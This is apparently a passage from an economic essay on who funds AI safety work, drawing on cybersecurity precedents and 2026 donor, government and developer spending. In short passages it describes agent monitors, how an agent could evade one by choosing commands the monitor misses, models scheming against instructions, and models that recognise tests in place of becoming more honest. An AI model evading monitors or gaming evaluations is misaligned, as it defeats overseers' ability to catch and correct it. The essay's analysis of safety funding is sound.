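| Open source: maintaining the code | Only a small part | Yes, every user | Poorly | Rarely | Volunteers, donors and a few large companies |

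Other people benefited for free in all six cases, but they were possible buyers in only some of them. When a shop protects its card data, banks and shoppers gain, but a rival shop still has to protect its own. But if someone fixes a flaw in OpenSSL, the rival gets the fix too. Companies therefore mostly waited for someone else to pay for vulnerability lists, ciphers and open-source code.

Companies tend to buy protection they can't get from someone else buying it, as long as they would bear much of the loss themselves or a law, contract or insurer makes it expensive to refuse. Governments and donors fund, or volunteers provide, most of the rest. Buyers' ability to judge a product seems to affect the quality of what they get more than how well it sells, as the trade in quick SOC 2 reports suggests.

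There are exceptions. Google pays for Project Zero, and a handful of sponsors pay for Let's Encrypt, because they gain enough from the work to cover its cost. RSA earned money from published mathematics, but it needed a patent, and public grants had already paid for the research. Companies that bear part of a loss also sometimes have too little motive to prevent it. California's disclosure law barely changed how often companies updated their web servers.

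Six cases can't prove this rule, especially when the explanation came after the cases, but the reasons behind it are general enough to try applying to AI.

### Nine kinds of work and their likely payers

| Work | Likely payer | Reason | Main source of money in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Businesses that use AI | They lose money when a chatbot or agent misbehaves, and each needs its own | Customers |
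| Red-teaming of a customer's own product | The company that sells the product | It gets a list of flaws it can check and fix | Customers |
| Agent monitoring | Businesses that run agents, and AI developers | An agent can do expensive damage to their own systems | Customers, investors and developers |
| Compliance audits | The audited company | A law or a customer's contract requires them | Audited companies |
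| Interpretability tools | Developers and some businesses | Engineers can use them to fix a model, but the science is unfinished | Developers, investors, donors and governments |
| Tests for deception in models | Developers and governments | Few others have the access or would pay for a result they could read for free | Donors, governments and developers |
| Shared evaluation software | Governments and donors | Anyone can copy it | Governments and donors |
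| AI incident databases | Governments | They are most useful when everyone contributes and everyone can read them | Governments |
| Alignment theory | Donors and governments | Results may take years, and competitors can use them | Donors and governments |

Guardrails and red-teaming are like the firewall in that they protect the company that buys them. If a bank hires testers to attack its chatbot, the testers find flaws in that chatbot, and a rival bank has to pay for its own test. Compliance audits are more like SOC 2, so they should sell well where a rule requires them, but many buyers will look for a cheap one.

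It is harder to say who will buy interpretability tools. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a post by the research group Apart, lists commercial openings in AI safety and gives medical imaging as a field where users need to understand a model's decisions. A hospital that could be sued over a missed tumour might well pay for a tool that explains them. But the tool needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a hospital using a closed model over the internet doesn't have. For the most capable closed models, the developer is almost the only possible customer.

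Public money supports some of this research. The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects including interpretability and control, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for charitable grants.

A test for deception puts a model in a situation where it could gain by misleading the people overseeing it, then compares what it says with what it did. A bank choosing a chatbot would want to see the result but would prefer not to pay for the test. The developer has more reason to pay, though a bad result could delay its product. Donors cover much of the funding shortfall. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood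 Research, which studies models that pretend to share their developers' aims. Apollo Research has also received a grant from a Berlin foundation that Manifund lists.

Hobbhahn's examples of shared evaluation tools are Inspect and Docent, which help researchers test models and study what agents did. Non-profit bodies developed both, though he thinks companies could have. A company could probably sell hosting or support for such a tool, but results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same software. A fee would drive away some of the academics and small testing groups that make it a common standard, a problem the CVE list also had.

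Each AI developer gains from reading about its competitors' failures but may suffer from publishing its own, so voluntary incident databases will tend to leave out the embarrassing ones. Governments can require reports and pay people to study them. Britain's October 2026 budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Companies may later sell analysis of these incidents to insurers, as they now sell analysis of CVE entries.

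Alignment theory is the study of what would keep a highly capable system's aims safe, often before anyone has built a system to test the answer on. In the table, it most resembles cipher research, which took years to yield a benefit, much of which went to people who hadn't funded it. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts events in the field's history and finds that the share in foundations and strategy fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The field has grown a great deal, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less work.

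Coefficient Giving approved some large grants for alignment research in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, was for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea.

The British government's Alignment Project has pooled over £27 million from several sources for about 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. OpenAI is therefore paying for research that its competitors can use, much as Google does with Project Zero.

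### How much money comes from donors, governments and developers

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025.

Manifund lists 12 other funders, and its estimates for all 13 add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with roughly $570 million for 2025. The total is uncertain because it double-counts some money that one funder gives to another, and because several entries are targets. For example, the $200 million for the adviser Longview Philanthropy comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. The OpenAI Foundation, with an estimated $250 million, had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November.

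Governments spend less, at least on the bodies that test advanced models. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the budget of CAISI, the US testing centre, at $11 million and the administration's request for the next fiscal year at $28 million. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories, which include CAISI, from $844 million to $729 million. Members of Congress who asked for full funding gave a slightly lower figure for CAISI, $10 million, as part of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

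Britain is spending more on AI security. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports over £415 million for it in the October budget, including another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release. The package also covers biological threats and ordinary cyber defence, so only part of it is for making AI systems safe. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, concern had grown after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing.

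Developers' spending on their own safety work is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development during 13–20 July. That figure covers only one week at one company and leaves out salaries.

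Staff numbers are also rough. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the research firm Glass.ai searched public sources and identified 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The first three said the count was too low but didn't offer a better number. Anthropic also said safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

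Safety work, broadly defined, may be larger. Apart's post compared $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. A commenter objected that much of the $67 billion pays for reliability, security and monitoring, and the author agreed. The figures are old, but any estimate of the share of a developer's budget spent on safety still depends on whether such work counts.

### Does commercial work help with more advanced AI?

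If a product sold to businesses today also protects against far more capable AI systems, its customers will pay for some of the safety work that donors would otherwise fund. Hobbhahn argues that such products are possible and calls them "AGI safety products". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

He expects the systems that first automate AI research to be scaled-up versions of current ones, with some advances in memory and in learning on the job, so tools for testing and monitoring would need adapting but not replacing. He also thinks that even if people can no longer follow a model's written reasoning, the code and messages it sends to other systems will probably stay readable for longer.

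He also expects methods and solutions to carry over from one problem to another. A good interpretability method could help a business find out why its chatbot invents facts and help a developer look for hidden aims in a model. Restrictions that stop a dishonest employee from copying secret files would also hinder a misaligned model that tried to copy them.

Agent monitoring is his best example. A monitor might record every command a coding agent runs, have another model score each one for risk, and send the highest-scoring commands to a person. A bank could use it to stop an agent that is about to delete a database, and a frontier developer could use much the same system to catch an agent trying to switch off its own logs.

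Software that catches agents' mistakes will probably carry over to deliberate evasion better than the evidence that it works. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous commands that agents run by mistake. An agent trying to escape notice would look for commands among the other 5%, and the monitor might catch almost none of them. The xz back door got past reviewers for a similar reason. A vendor could have a model try to evade the monitor and measure how often it succeeds, but a bank that worries mainly about mistakes has little reason to pay for that test.

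Selling to businesses has other advantages. BlueDot argues that revenue is a reality check, which applies well to monitors because one that raises too many false alarms will lose customers. Hobbhahn says customers also give a company real data on how agents fail. He expects that a team could spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. Investors can supply that much, but the largest donors now can too.

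The main objection is that customers pull a company towards what they need this year, as OpenSSL's customers did. Hobbhahn concedes that companies can get "pulled sideways" towards short-term profit, and that many parts of AI safety would gain nothing from having to be profitable. Apart's post advises founders to take investment late and keep control of the company, because investors invest for profit. This advice protects founders from pressure by investors but does little about pressure from customers, who can decline to buy.

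Agent monitoring still seems a good candidate. Businesses want it for their own reasons, and at least the logging, access limits and review systems should also be useful with more capable agents. I am reluctant to extend this argument to a company whose customers buy only privacy filters, even if its founders care about advanced AI.

Ralston argues that profit alone is unlikely to solve some dangers, including misaligned systems, authoritarian rule entrenched by surveillance, and the social damage when people can no longer agree on what is real. He thinks such dangers need international cooperation as well as public money. He also presents safety products as a way to speed up the adoption of AI. That helps sell them, but it would be a drawback if AI capabilities are already advancing faster than anyone can oversee, as he says they are.

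### Where the precedent is too hopeful

The most serious difference is that an AI developer could cause far more harm than it could ever pay for. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $200 billion, and the Gordon–Loeb limit on sensible security spending is about 37% of that, or $74 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 billion and its limit is $3.7 billion. The right amount to spend could be well below either limit, but the developer counts only a twentieth of the harm.

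A court could try to close this gap by penalizing near misses more heavily, since they are more common. Suppose a near miss is 20 times as likely as the catastrophe, and the same precautions reduce both by the same proportion. To make the developer face the full $200 billion, the penalty for each near miss would have to be $1 trillion, the whole value of the company. If near misses were 50 times as likely, the penalty would have to be $400 billion, but Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

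The people who run an AI developer could lose their lives in a catastrophe, not just the value of their shares, so they may spend more on safety than the calculation suggests. But managers have less reason to hold back if they believe a careless competitor would build the same system anyway.

Buyers also learn very little from catastrophes until it is too late. Viruses and card fraud happened constantly, so security companies could see which defences failed, and customers learned roughly what a breach cost. There is no such record for AI disasters. Hobbhahn replies that since late 2024 researchers have been able to study "baby versions" of failures theorists had predicted, such as models that scheme against their instructions. The break-in at Hugging Face was another warning to developers. Small failures like these help if they resemble the large ones, but models that give fewer deceptive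 answers may have become better at recognising tests rather than more honest.

Outside vendors may find less to sell than antivirus companies did, because developers can build safety into their models. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring that OpenAI runs and pays for itself. Only the developer can retrain a closed model or watch everything that happens inside it.

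Companies may pay for AI safety tools even if model developers include some for free. Windows has long come with free antivirus software, yet companies still pay for endpoint protection, some of it from Microsoft. A business may use models from several developers and want one set of rules for all of them. It may also prefer a monitor from a company that didn't make the model, for the same reason that investors don't let a company audit its own accounts.

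For work on the most advanced models, the shortage of buyers is a harder limit to overcome. More government testing would add a customer whose income doesn't depend on releasing the model. But if governments hire their own testers, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, private suppliers may receive little of the money.

### Where the precedent is too gloomy

Having few buyers makes free-riding less of a problem. Suppose a $100 million research programme would prevent failures that cost developers $1 billion in total. If that benefit were split among 10,000 firms, as it is with shared code, each would gain $100,000 and none would pay for the research alone. If it were split equally among five developers, each would gain $200 million, so any one of them could profitably fund the whole programme.

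AI developers don't always fund shared safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, set up an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Manifund found no new grantees of the fund in 2026 and concludes that it seems to be winding down. Each developer may have hoped the others would contribute more, or may have preferred to do the research itself. The Alignment Project has raised more money from companies, donors and government.

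Research inside a developer can also pay for itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made chatbots much more useful to ordinary customers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes it as having been absorbed into mainstream machine learning. A developer that finds a better way to make models follow instructions gains a better product, even if competitors eventually copy the method.

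It is unclear how much alignment research works like this. Customers notice when a model ignores their instructions or invents a court case. They won't notice if it misleads people only when it is unlikely to be caught, so a developer that fixes this will gain few sales. The developer might still benefit by avoiding an incident inside the company, where its most capable models are often used first.

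Governments can also change the answers to the four questions. The Federal Reserve made American banks liable for cash-machine fraud, and legislators could make AI developers liable for harms they can afford to pay for. For larger harms, legislators could require developers to spend money on safety beforehand.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between making models more capable, safety research and serving customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. Extra computing power for safety can come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it also postpones the better services that more advanced models would provide.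 When those services are valuable enough, taking it from current customers sacrifices less.

In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the risk at full speed is only 25%, it falls to 14%. These numbers depend on how quickly safety research is assumed to reduce the danger, which nobody has measured, so they are more useful for judging the choice of funding than for estimating the actual risk. In this model, customers would get slower or scarcer service so that safety research could be done, whether or not they would have chosen to pay for it.

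AI safety also has much richer donors than open-source security had. OpenSSL received $2,000 in donations in the year before Heartbleed. Donors are expected to give $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, about two-thirds of what Gartner expects businesses to spend on securing AI. Donations can therefore fund some of the work that finds no customer, on a much larger scale than they did for open-source maintainers.

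That money may be less dependable than it looks because, as The Next Web points out, founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on the same handful of companies. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving by default donates its stakes in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. But a fall in the value of AI companies could still shrink donations and developers' safety budgets at the same time.
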